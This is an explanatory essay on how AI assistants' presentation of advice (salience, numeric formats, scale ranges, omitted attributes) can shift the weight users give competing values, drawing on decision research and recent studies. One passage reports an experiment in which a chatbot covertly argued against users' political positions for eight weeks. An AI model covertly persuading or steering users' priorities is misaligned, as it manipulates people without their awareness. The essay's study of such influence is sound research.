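# How AI advice changes the weight people give to competing values

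## What it means for advice to change how much a value counts

An adviser who recommends nothing still chooses which considerations to mention, in what order and in how much detail. Those choices can affect how much each consideration counts in the other person's decision. AI systems now act as advisers on a large scale. Courts and child welfare agencies give their staff software that predicts one bad outcome, although the staff's decisions have to balance several considerations, and ordinary users ask chat assistants about private dilemmas. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that in roughly 6% of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, people wanted a view on what they themselves should do. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers. The transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

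Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A pays better, and Job B leaves more time for family. They already know the salaries and hours of both jobs, and they lean towards B. They ask an AI assistant what to consider. The reply covers both sides without recommending either job. Under pay, it lists the two salaries and the difference per month and over five years. Under family, it has one sentence saying that time at home matters too. The reply is accurate and tells them nothing new, but after reading it they take Job A.

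### The additive model

An *attribute* is a feature on which options differ, such as salary or evenings at home. A *value* is something a person or institution cares about. An attribute may serve or measure a value imperfectly. For example, evenings at home are a fair but incomplete measure of closeness to family. A *weight* is how much a given difference on one attribute counts in the decision, relative to the others. The ratio of two weights is a *trade-off rate*, which is how much of one attribute a person would give up for a unit of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes the same idea in terms of objectives, as how much someone must gain on one to make up for doing less well on another.

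Decision analysts often combine these in a weighted sum:

U = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is an option's score on attribute i, wᵢ is the weight on that attribute, and U is the option's overall worth to the person. The weights add up to 1, and the person picks the option with the highest U. Suppose the person with the two offers scores Job A at 8 out of 10 on pay and 3 on family, and Job B at 5 on pay and 7 on family.

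| Weight on pay | Weight on family | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 3/7 | 5.86 | 5.86 | tie |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 5.8 | A |

The choice switches to A when the weight on pay passes 4/7. A is three points better on pay and four points worse on family, so it wins once a point of pay is worth more than 4/3 points of family. The person would give up one point of family for a point of pay at equal weights, and one and a half points at a pay weight of 0.6, although the facts about both jobs are the same.

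The final choice is a crude measure of whether advice has changed the weights. A large increase in the weight on pay, from 0.30 to 0.55, leaves B as the top choice, while a tiny increase from 0.56 to 0.58 changes the decision. Weights affect the choice only when each option is better than the other on some attribute, so a third job that was worse than B on both attributes would lose to B whatever the weights.

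Many people don't weigh and add up every attribute when they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted several models to people's choices between homes to rent and between films, and the full weighted sum gave the best account of only 40% of participants. The others took shortcuts. In the studies of homes, about half the sample relied on a single attribute. The additive model is still useful for comparison, but when someone decides on one attribute, their weights change abruptly rather than gradually, and the attribute that advice emphasizes may determine the choice by itself.

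### Three routes from advice to decision

Someone who leaned towards B, talked to an assistant and chose A may have got there in any of three ways.

**Changed beliefs.** The assistant points out that Job A allows two days a week at home, which the person had missed. The person raises A's family score from 3 to 5 but keeps the weights equal, so A now wins 6.5 to 6.0.

**Changed weights.** The scores stay at 8 and 3, 5 and 7, and the weight on pay rises past 4/7.

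The assistant may **argue for a conclusion**. It makes a case for A, perhaps by saying that a higher salary now will raise every later one. This is *persuasion*, an attempt to move someone towards a particular conclusion by argument or appeal. The argument may change the listener's beliefs or weights along the way, but the listener can usually see which conclusion it is meant to support.

Advice can change a person's beliefs or the weight they give to a value, and the two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separates them for a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit an offence, then balances that risk against other considerations, including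 the defendant's liberty. A software prediction will lead to more detention if it raises the judge's estimate, or if it leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the judge give the same risk more weight. A rise in detentions is not enough to tell which of these occurred. The difference matters because the court bought the software to improve the estimate, whereas a new balance between risk and liberty is a change of policy.

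Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, using the example of a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave the resident wrongly believing that the land is degraded scrub. Or the resident might understand the forest's condition correctly but, under pressure they do not notice, come to believe that economic needs should override environmental protection.

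Advice can change how much a value counts without recommending anything or applying pressure. The reply about the two jobs only has to give pay more *salience*, meaning that pay draws more attention in that presentation, or put pay in a form that is easier to judge and compare. Giving the two sides roughly equal treatment, with one heading each, does not prevent this.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides direct evidence that a conversation without recommendations can change people's priorities. The study gave 200 American adults real dilemmas to advise on, including one about a better-paid job in another city. Three quarters of them discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them reason without recommending anything or advocating any values. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.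 Compared with reading, the conversations shifted people's reported priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The study measured these priorities with a general questionnaire about values, so it does not show that salary itself gained weight in the choice of job.

### Why the user may not notice

Users can check a false statement or recognise an argument, and recognising an argument can weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for positions on policy issues. Telling participants about the persuasive purpose cut the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3, and those participants also argued back more. A reply with six lines on pay and one on family gives users much less to dispute. The imbalance may also be unintended, in which case there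 is no persuasive purpose to disclose.

Users may also mistake the result for their own thinking. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises this worry about chatbots that framed policy issues in terms of particular values. Participants generally treated the chatbot as a neutral aide and could adopt its reasons while believing they had only clarified their own. Liking or trusting the assistant is also a poor warning sign, since participants' ratings of the assistant in the study by Rahman and colleagues did not predict how far their priorities moved.

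People are at least partly aware of their own weights. Morris and colleagues asked participants what weights they had used and compared the answers with weights inferred from 100 choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found lower average correlations, between 0.34 and 0.54, for hypothetical choices between schools. In 16% to 21% of those decisions, the stated weights pointed to a different school from the inferred ones.

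Part of the gap arises because the two teams calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues correlated across the attributes within each person, so participants scored well if they ranked how much each attribute mattered to them roughly right. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people, one attribute at a time, which tests whether people who say they care unusually much about graduation rates, for example, really do. That test is harder, but noise does not explain the whole shortfall. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, simulated choosers with perfect self-knowledge reached a correlation of 0.79, while human participants reached 0.52.

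Both teams asked people what their weights were, but not whether those weights had changed. Someone can correctly report that pay made up 60% of the decision without knowing that it would have made up 50% before the chat.

### A weight means nothing without a range

"Pay and family matter equally to me" is a complete statement of priorities only once the person says how much pay and how much family time they mean. Suppose ten-point scales run from $40,000 to $80,000 a year for pay and from zero to twenty free evening hours a week for family. Equal weights then make $4,000 a year worth two hours a week, or $2,000 for each weekly hour. If the weight on pay rises to 0.6 and the weight on family falls to 0.4, each weekly hour is worth about $1,333. Now suppose Job A offers $72,000 and 6 free hours, and Job B offers $60,000 and 14. Job A pays $12,000 more for eight fewer hours, or $1,500 for each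 hour given up, so the person would choose Job B under equal weights and Job A under the new ones.

Suppose the pay scale now runs only from the worse offer to the better one, with $60,000 at zero and $72,000 at ten, while the family scale stays the same. If the person still says the two are "equally important", Job A wins by 6.5 to 3.5. An hour a week with the family is now worth $600, though nobody has discussed priorities. To keep the original value of $2,000, the weight on pay would have to drop to about 0.23. An assistant makes this same change when it scores salaries against the offers at hand but family time against a broader idea of family life.

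People are not good at adjusting the weight they give an attribute when its range of outcomes changes. Fischer (1995) tested the principle that an attribute should get more weight as this range widens, and found that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports adjustments smaller than the theory requires.

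*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance for policy analysts, therefore warns against setting weights by importance alone. For a family buying a car, safety is highly important, but it should have little weight in the choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. The guide recommends that analysts consider how much the swing from the worst option to the best one matters, then vary the weights to see whether the ranking holds. In the guide's illustration, the ranking changes when one criterion's weight rises from 50% to 60% at the expense of two others. The first option goes from leading 85 to 78.5 to trailing 82.5 to 83.

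### A value with no attribute to stand for it

The sum includes only the attributes someone has put into it. If a comparison of the two jobs has rows for salary, pension, commute and promotion but none for family, family has a weight of zero in that comparison, however much the person cares about it. Commuting time might reflect a little of that concern, but poorly.

People may not supply the missing row themselves. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already faced in earnest, and then to tick the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28. In the first study, with 62 usable responses, students ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of those unaided. Some of the others may have seemed relevant only because they were on the list. But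 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

An assistant's answer to "what should I consider?" serves the same purpose as that master list. It can remind the user of a value they had forgotten, and most people would welcome that change in weights. It can also omit a value, and the user may well not add it back.

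### Reweighting and value drift

*Reweighting* is a change in trade-off rates that comes from how advice is presented, while beliefs about the facts stay the same. The fuller treatment of pay, the redrawn scale and the missing row can all cause it. Learning that Job A allows two days at home does not count, because that changes a belief about the facts. Reweighting occurs whenever a different presentation would have led to a different rate, even if the person had no settled weights beforehand. Whether people have such weights is disputed. The term does not imply that the change is bad.

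*Value drift* is reweighting that lasts beyond the advised decision or builds up over many decisions. There is much less evidence for it. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task, in which people faced a new dilemma without an assistant, and they leave open whether the effects of repeated use would accumulate. Sharma and colleagues argue that they could, since a person who acts on distorted priorities ends up in circumstances that reflect them. For example, the person who took Job A has new colleagues and perhaps a bigger mortgage. Nobody has yet measured this mechanism in practice.

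Small nudges also do not necessarily add up to a large change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their position on universal basic income for eight weeks. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The study tested arguments about a single policy, so it does not rule out gradual change in how much weight people give to values, but claims of such change need evidence.

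An investigator who suspects an AI adviser of changing how much weight a person gives to a value has to answer a series of questions in order, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

1. Did the advice change anything? This takes a comparison with people who had no advice, or had the same content in another form.
2. Did it change what people believe about the options? If so, how much of the change in their decisions do the new beliefs account for?
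3. With beliefs accounted for, did a trade-off rate move? Between which attributes, over what ranges, and by how much?
4. Did the presentation move it, or did an argument that the person heard and accepted?
5. Did the change outlast the decision, or grow with further use?
6. Is it objectionable, and if it is, what change to the advice would prevent it?

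## Why attributes that are easy to compare or put in numbers gain weight

An investigator who suspects an AI adviser of changing people's trade-offs can use the form of the advice to make a good first guess about which attribute to watch. An attribute tends to gain weight when readers can tell whether a given level of it is good or bad, when its levels differ sharply between the options, or when readers can easily compare those levels. The evidence comes from studies of people pricing goods and choosing between hotels, employees and charities, with no AI involved.

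### Two music dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students judged the two side by side (*joint evaluation*) and said how much they would pay for each. The rest judged only one (*separate evaluation*) and did not know the other existed.

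Hsee published the average prices as a graph, and *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, a web essay on Read the Sequences, gives the figures. Students who saw only the tidy dictionary offered $24, and those who saw only the torn one offered $20. Students who saw both offered $19 for the tidy one and $27 for the torn one. The $4 gap between the separate groups could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal, a $12 swing between seeing one dictionary and seeing both, is very unlikely to be.

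Hsee explains the reversal by *evaluability*, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given level of an attribute is good or bad. A student who sees only the torn dictionary, and doesn't know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, can't tell whether 20,000 is a lot, so the number barely affects the offer. The student does know that a torn cover is bad, and offers less because of it. A student who sees only the tidy dictionary learns just as little from "10,000 entries", but knows that "like new" is good. The covers therefore account for most of the difference between the two groups' offers.

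When the two dictionaries are side by side, anyone can see that one has twice as many entries as the other, so the number of entries now affects the price. The comparison adds little weight to the condition of the cover, which was already easy to judge. Most people who want a dictionary care more about its contents than its cover, so they value the larger one more.

If this explanation is right, when people move from separate to joint evaluation, the attribute that was hard to judge alone should gain weight relative to the one that was easy. Their preferences will reverse only if the hard attribute matters enough, or differs enough between the options, to outweigh the easy one.

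Hsee tested this on 112 students who set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a computer language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, from 1 to 4. Grades scored 3.7 and programs 2.1, so experience should count for more when students see both candidates, and it did. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the average salaries in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Students who saw only one candidate gave $32,700 to the programmer with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both gave them $31,200 and $33,200, respectively.

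### Paying more for less

Each dictionary had a real advantage over the other, as did each programmer, but in *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) one option was better overall. Students priced a serving of ice cream sold on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. Other students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The small set had 24 pieces, all intact. The large set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces.

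| Option | Price when seen alone | Price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Ice cream: 7 oz, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream: 8 oz, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Dinnerware: 24 pieces, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Dinnerware: 40 pieces, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |

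When the students evaluated the options separately, they offered about 40% more for the smaller serving and the smaller set. Again, the reason is that few people know whether 8 ounces of ice cream is generous, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. The students judged the amount by how full the cup was, which misled them. Hsee points out that nobody knowingly preferred the worse option, since the students who saw one serving couldn't know that the other held more.

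The questionnaire stated the number of ounces, but this did not prevent the reversal. The same reversal appeared when Hsee repeated the study with life-size drawings and no measurements. So people do not give an attribute more weight merely because it is stated as a number.

### What makes a number easy to judge

Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at college, given her score on an invented exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew nothing about the distribution of scores, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

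| What the rater knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the scale | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no reference point, a 300-point difference in exam scores changed their ratings by 0.7, which could have been due to chance. Students who knew the average score treated scores as either good or bad, with little distinction within each category. For students who knew the range, each increase in score affected the rating, and the same 300-point difference changed it by 5.3. The exam was equally relevant to the decision in all three groups, and every student knew that a higher score was better.

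Hsee and colleagues cite a real survey that produced the same flat response. Separate groups said what they would pay to save birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Presumably the respondents cared about birds, but they had no idea how many bird deaths would count as a large number.

One sentence of context can change which option people favour. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who learned nothing more priced the 20-disc model higher when the models were shown separately ($256 to $212), but the 5-disc model higher when they were shown together ($228 to $204). Other students also read that most models have ratings between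 0.002% and 0.012%. They priced the 5-disc model higher both when the models were shown separately ($222 to $177) and when they were shown together ($222 to $186).

Explaining one attribute but not the other can have the opposite effect. In another experiment, students priced televisions, one rated 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, the other rated 40 and 18. When both ratings were unexplained index numbers, students offered more for the clearer television whether they saw the two together or separately. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was a length in months. Students who saw only one television now tended to offer more for the one with the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the one with the clearer picture.

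These experiments do not isolate reweighting, because they also give people information. Someone who is told the usual range of distortion ratings learns a fact about the market. A student who sees both dictionaries learns that a music dictionary can have 20,000 entries, and might reasonably think less of one with 10,000. The experiments show which attribute will count for more, but part of the change may come from what people now believe about the options. To separate this from reweighting, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts in different forms.

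### Contrast between the options

Evaluability is whether a person can understand what a given level of an attribute means. Even an attribute that everyone understands can gain or lose weight depending on how far apart the options are on it. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) presents an economic model of this effect. In the model, a product's attribute is salient when it stands out from its average level across the options more than the product's other attributes stand out from theirs. Buyers then give the salient attribute disproportionate weight.

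A simple measure of how far an attribute stands out is the gap between its level and the average, divided by their sum:

contrast = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Here a is the option's level on the attribute and ā is the average across the options. The measure rises with the gap between them and falls when the same gap separates larger numbers, so $100 stands out more on a bill of $200 than on a bill of $1,200. If q is quality in dollars and p is price, a buyer who weighs both equally values an option at q − p. A buyer who focuses on price values it at δq − p, and one who focuses on quality values it at q − δp. The factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of the attribute that stands out less.

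Suppose a traveller is choosing between two hotels. The plain one is worth $600 to them and costs $200, and the comfortable one is worth $820 and costs $400. The comfortable hotel offers $220 more in quality for $200 more in price, so it should win by $20. Flights and meals will cost another $1,000 either way. An adviser can list the price of each hotel or the price of each whole trip. Both lists are accurate, but with δ at 0.7 the two lists lead to different choices.

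| Prices listed | Contrast in price (plain, comfortable) | Contrast in quality (plain, comfortable) | What stands out | Comfortable hotel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel only: $200 and $400 | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.07 | Price | 0.7 × 220 − 200 = −$46 |
| Whole trip: $1,200 and $1,400 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.07 | Quality | 220 − 0.7 × 200 = +$80 |

The example also fits a more general result of the model, that choices tilt towards the option with the higher ratio of quality to price. If the price is the hotel bill alone, the plain hotel gives $3.00 of quality per dollar and the comfortable one gives $2.05. If the price is the cost of the whole trip, the comfortable hotel gives $0.59 per dollar and the plain one gives $0.50.

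An option that nobody chooses can also affect the choice. If the list of hotel bills includes a third hotel, as comfortable as the second but priced at $700, the average price rises from $300 to $433, and the comfortable hotel's $400 is now close to average. Its contrast in price drops to 0.04, slightly below its contrast in quality, so its quality now stands out more than its price. The traveller now values it at 820 − 0.7 × 400, or $540. The plain hotel, whose low price still stands out, is worth 0.7 × 600 − 200, or $220. The traveller switches to the comfortable hotel because of an alternative they would never book. Bordalo and colleagues use the model to account for such decoy effects.

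The calculation uses only the levels of the attributes, not how they are displayed. If a hotel website shows one cash symbol for every $100, four symbols and "$400" represent the same level and produce the same contrast. The model in this form predicts that replacing the figure with the symbols will make no difference.

### The same facts with one side in numbers

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested that kind of replacement. They ran 21 preregistered experiments, eight of them in the main paper, with about 23,000 participants in total. In nearly all the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better on a different attribute. Half the participants saw the first attribute in numbers and the second in words, symbols or bars, and the other half saw the formats swapped.

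In the hotel experiment, Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. All participants learned that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five stars. One group saw the ratings as "5.0" and "3.0" and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other group saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. Hotel Luxe was chosen by 51.6% of the group that saw ratings in numbers and 33.0% of the group that saw prices in numbers. These shares should have been equal if format made no difference.

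Chang and colleagues use the term *quantification fixation* for this tendency to favour the option that is better on the numerical attribute. They found it in all eight main experiments.

| Choice | Option counted | Chosen when its stronger attribute was in numbers | Chosen when the other attribute was in numbers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
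| Summer intern | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee to promote | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker to hire, for real pay | Better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, real donation, in person | Better accountability and finance score | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
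| Public works project, round numbers | More benefit, less efficiency | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Charity, real donation, national sample | Better accountability and finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The paper reports a standardised effect size, Cohen's h, for five of these comparisons. It ranges from 0.245 for the hired worker to 0.623 for the national sample. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The differences in percentage points are easier to interpret. A gap of 18.6 points between randomly assigned groups implies that at least about 19 in every 100 people would have booked the other hotel if they had seen the other format. The true share may be higher, because switches in the opposite direction would cancel out in the totals.

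The promotion experiment also had two groups that saw both attributes in the same format, either numbers or words. The employee more likely to advance received 27.9% of the choices when both attributes were in numbers and 32.7% when both were in words, a difference that could be chance. Putting only that employee's strength in numbers raised the share to 44.2%, and putting only the rival's strength in numbers lowered it to 21.8%. Mixing the formats therefore affected the choice much more than switching both attributes from words to numbers.

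The effect persisted when money was at stake. In the hiring experiment, participants picked a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They knew the worker's scores in a maths game and a game about angles. The maths score predicted trivia performance better, so participants who saw the angles score in numbers tended to make worse hires and earned about 6% less. The researchers also ran the charity choice through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, where users voted on which of two environmental charities would receive $1,000. Only 236 of the planned 1,000 people took part. The votes shifted by 12.7 points towards the charity that was better on the numerical attribute, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065).

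### Are people right to trust the more precise figure?

The swing towards numbers could reflect what people know instead of a change in their priorities. "Excellent" might mean anything from 4.5 to 5, so it is less exact than "5", and it is reasonable to give vague information less weight than exact information. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with symbols. The gap between $100 and $400 may simply feel larger than the gap between one cash symbol and four.

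Several of the experiments made the two formats equivalent. For the conference sites, participants could see a key while they chose, which stated that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. For the promotion, they read that "almost certain" meant 95% and "likely" meant 70%. Readers of either version could recover the same facts, yet the shifts were still 17.2 and 22.4 points. For the interns, the numerical grades were ranges, such as 93 to 97%, and the alternative was letter grades. An "A" is about as precise as that range and just as familiar to an American reader, yet the numerical grade still gained weight.

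*Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* reports a more direct test of whether people reward precision. Participants chose between a cheap restaurant that was far away and an expensive one nearby. The numerical attribute appeared either as a single figure, such as $35, or as a range, such as $25 to $45. If people were rewarding precision, the range should have weakened the effect, but the estimated change was only 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +9. Precision could still play some part, but a modest one compared with the overall shift of 20 points.

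Participants might also have taken the numbers as a hint that whoever measured the attribute thought it mattered. The researchers showed 500 people the layout of the restaurant listings, with either cost or distance in figures and the values left blank, and asked which attribute mattered more. Cost came first for 72.4% of them when it was in figures and for 76.4% when distance was, so putting an attribute in figures did not detectably raise its stated importance. Among other participants who made the actual choice, however, putting cost in figures had raised the share picking the cheaper restaurant from 59.4% to 85.4%. Asking people what matters to them could therefore miss an effect of this size, although the two results come from separate groups and the importance question came before anyone had seen real options.

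People misjudging the gaps between options does not explain the results either. In another supplementary experiment, 77.6% of participants correctly said that the options differed by the same amount on the numerical attribute as on the one shown in bars, and drawing attention to those differences did not weaken the effect. People may reasonably give numbers more weight because they find them more trustworthy or assume that experts rely on them, but Chang and colleagues leave that question for later work.

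### Ease of comparison

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect largely to *comparison fluency*, or how easily people can use information to judge differences. People can quickly subtract 3 from 5, but to compare "excellent" with "moderate" they may first have to turn both words into numbers, even when they have a key. People respond more to differences they can grasp easily, so the numerical attribute has more influence on their choice.

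If that is right, numbers should lose their advantage when they are hard to use. The researchers tested this with two proposals for a city park. One scored 75% for benefit to the community and 25% for efficiency, and the other scored the reverse. Some participants saw the numerical scores as 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92, fractions that people in an earlier check had rated much harder to use.

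| Attribute in numbers | Chose the project with more benefit: round numbers | Chose the project with more benefit: awkward fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Efficiency | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| Shift towards the numerical attribute | +9.1 points | −5.7 points |

With awkward fractions, the shift went slightly the other way, towards the attribute shown as a bar. A second experiment with different values also found a weaker effect for awkward numbers. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers directly changed how easy the numbers were to compare while keeping the facts and the use of numerals constant. Two further experiments asked participants how comfortable, confident and at ease they felt using each kind of information. Their answers statistically accounted for part of the effect. This is weaker evidence, because people may feel confident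 about an attribute after relying on it.

The format had a larger effect on people who felt more comfortable with numbers. The national sample of 602 American adults took a short test of numerical understanding (*objective numeracy*) and rated how good they were with numbers and how useful they found them (*subjective numeracy*). At average subjective numeracy, the format shifted the choice of charity by 30 points, and each step up the six-point subjective scale added about 10 more. Test scores made no reliable difference to the size of the shift. Researchers can't assign numeracy at random, so some other trait that goes with confidence could explain the result.

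The experiments can't show whether numerical attributes gain weight because they are easier to compare or because comparing them feels easier, since both are usually true of numbers. Better memory for numbers seems to explain little of the effect. In a repeat of the hotel study, participants later recalled 93.3% of the numerical values and 91.7% of the others, and the difference in recall did not predict which hotel they had chosen.

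### One hotel at a time

If the effect comes from comparing options, it should weaken when people see only one. In a supplementary experiment, 1,000 participants saw either Hotel Luxe or Hotel Milton and said whether they would book it. Of those who saw Hotel Luxe, 72.4% would book it when its rating was in numbers and 40.2% when its price was. That 32-point gap is larger than when the hotels were shown side by side. But the format made no significant difference for Hotel Milton, which 49.6% would book with the rating in numbers and 45.4% with the price in numbers. If the numerical attribute always gained weight, showing the price as "$100" should have made this cheap hotel more attractive.

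The effect can occur when people see only one option, but the evidence is mixed. The participants still had a basis for comparison because they knew the full range of prices and ratings on the site, so they could tell that "$400" was near the top. That also reconciles these results with Hsee's ice cream study, where an exact number of ounces had little influence on buyers who didn't know what a normal serving was.

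### Predictions for an assistant's comparison table

AI assistants often answer requests for advice with a table that compares the options on each attribute. The experiments above used short, fixed descriptions of hotels, employees and household goods, while an assistant's table may follow a long conversation about the user's own life. Predictions about these tables based on the experiments still need to be tested.

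| Feature of the table | Attribute predicted to gain weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute in figures, the others in words or symbols | The one in figures | Chang and colleagues, all eight main experiments |
| Every attribute in the same format | None, as far as format goes | Chang and colleagues, promotion |
| Figures that need converting before anyone can compare them | The attributes in simpler form | Chang and colleagues, park proposals |
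| The usual range given for one unfamiliar score but not for another | The one with the range | Hsee and colleagues, exam scores |
| Costs common to all options left out | The price, because its contrast rises | Bordalo and colleagues, salience model |
| Options side by side instead of one at a time | The one that was hard to judge alone | Hsee, dictionaries |

In the earlier example, Job A pays $72,000 and leaves 6 free evening hours a week, while Job B pays $60,000 and leaves 14. A table that gives the salaries in dollars but describes time for family as "limited" and "good" should make users more likely to choose Job A. Giving the hours in figures should remove that advantage. If the assistant also subtracts rent and bills and reports $1,500 a month left over against $500, the contrast in pay looks much greater than it does between the salaries, although the difference is still $1,000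 a month. The direction of each predicted effect is more certain than its size, because the shifts in the main experiments ranged from 9 to 30 points.

Mixed formats will favour some kinds of value more often than others, because pay, price and distance already come in numbers, while closeness to family or the culture of a workplace usually doesn't. Chang and colleagues give the example of cancer treatments, where a patient may have to weigh life expectancy in figures against quality of life described in words. A numerical risk score beside a written case history has the same structure. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect may weaken or reverse where people find it distasteful to put numbers on something, as in moral choices or the choice of a partner. Many of the dilemmas people bring to a chat assistant are of that kind, so a test should include some.

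A comparison table can also restore weight to an important attribute that the user had been neglecting. Suppose someone is looking for a care home for a parent and asks an assistant about one home at a time. The first has a newly decorated lounge and provides 3.1 hours of nursing per resident per day. The second has worn carpets and provides 4.3 hours. Few relatives know whether 3.1 hours is a lot, but everyone can judge a lounge, so the first home should make the better impression. Once both homes are in one table, the user can see that the second offers over an hour more care each day. Nursing should then gain weight, as the number of entries did with the dictionaries, and decoration should lose it. For a relative who cares mainly about nursing, that would bring the decision closer to their own priorities. The table would work against this if it described the staffing levels as "adequate"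 and "good" but gave the monthly fees in dollars.

Seeing options side by side can give more weight to an attribute that people wouldn't call the more important one. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which participants considered two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour over money. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they evaluated the settlements separately, 71% rated the equal one higher. The same reversal appeared when MBA students considered job offers that paid them well but paid similar colleagues more. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that such findings do not settle which way of judging is reliable. One explanation for the reversal is that a payment of $600 is hard to judge alone, whereas unequal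 treatment is obvious. Another is that people feel they should take the money but want to be treated fairly, and seeing one option at a time gives them more freedom to follow what they want. Under either explanation, an assistant's table of job offers should lead users to give more weight to their own salary and less to equal treatment with colleagues.

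## What happens when a tool includes or explains an attribute

Someone has to decide that a tool will cover an attribute before the tool can present it in figures or words. Some tools ask users about a handful of attributes and rank the options on those alone. Others predict an outcome and list the attributes that drove the prediction. Both choices are visible on the screen, so an investigator can check them first, without access to the software. The main experiments on these choices predate the chat assistants that people now use for advice. More recent tests with language models differ too much from those experiments to count as replications.

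### Shopping for a tent

Häubl and Murray (2003) set up an online shop for backpacking tents with a *recommendation agent*, a program that asks shoppers what they want and ranks products to match. They describe the experiment in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology*, edited by Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch (2005). One group stated how important weight and warranty were to them, and the other did the same for durability and fly fabric. The agent then ranked the tents using only those two answers, although shoppers could still look at every tent.

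For some shoppers, the lighter tents were less durable, so they had to trade low weight against durability. The vast majority of them chose a tent that was better on the attributes their agent had covered. For other shoppers, the lighter tents were also more durable, and the agent's coverage made no difference, as the additive model predicts.

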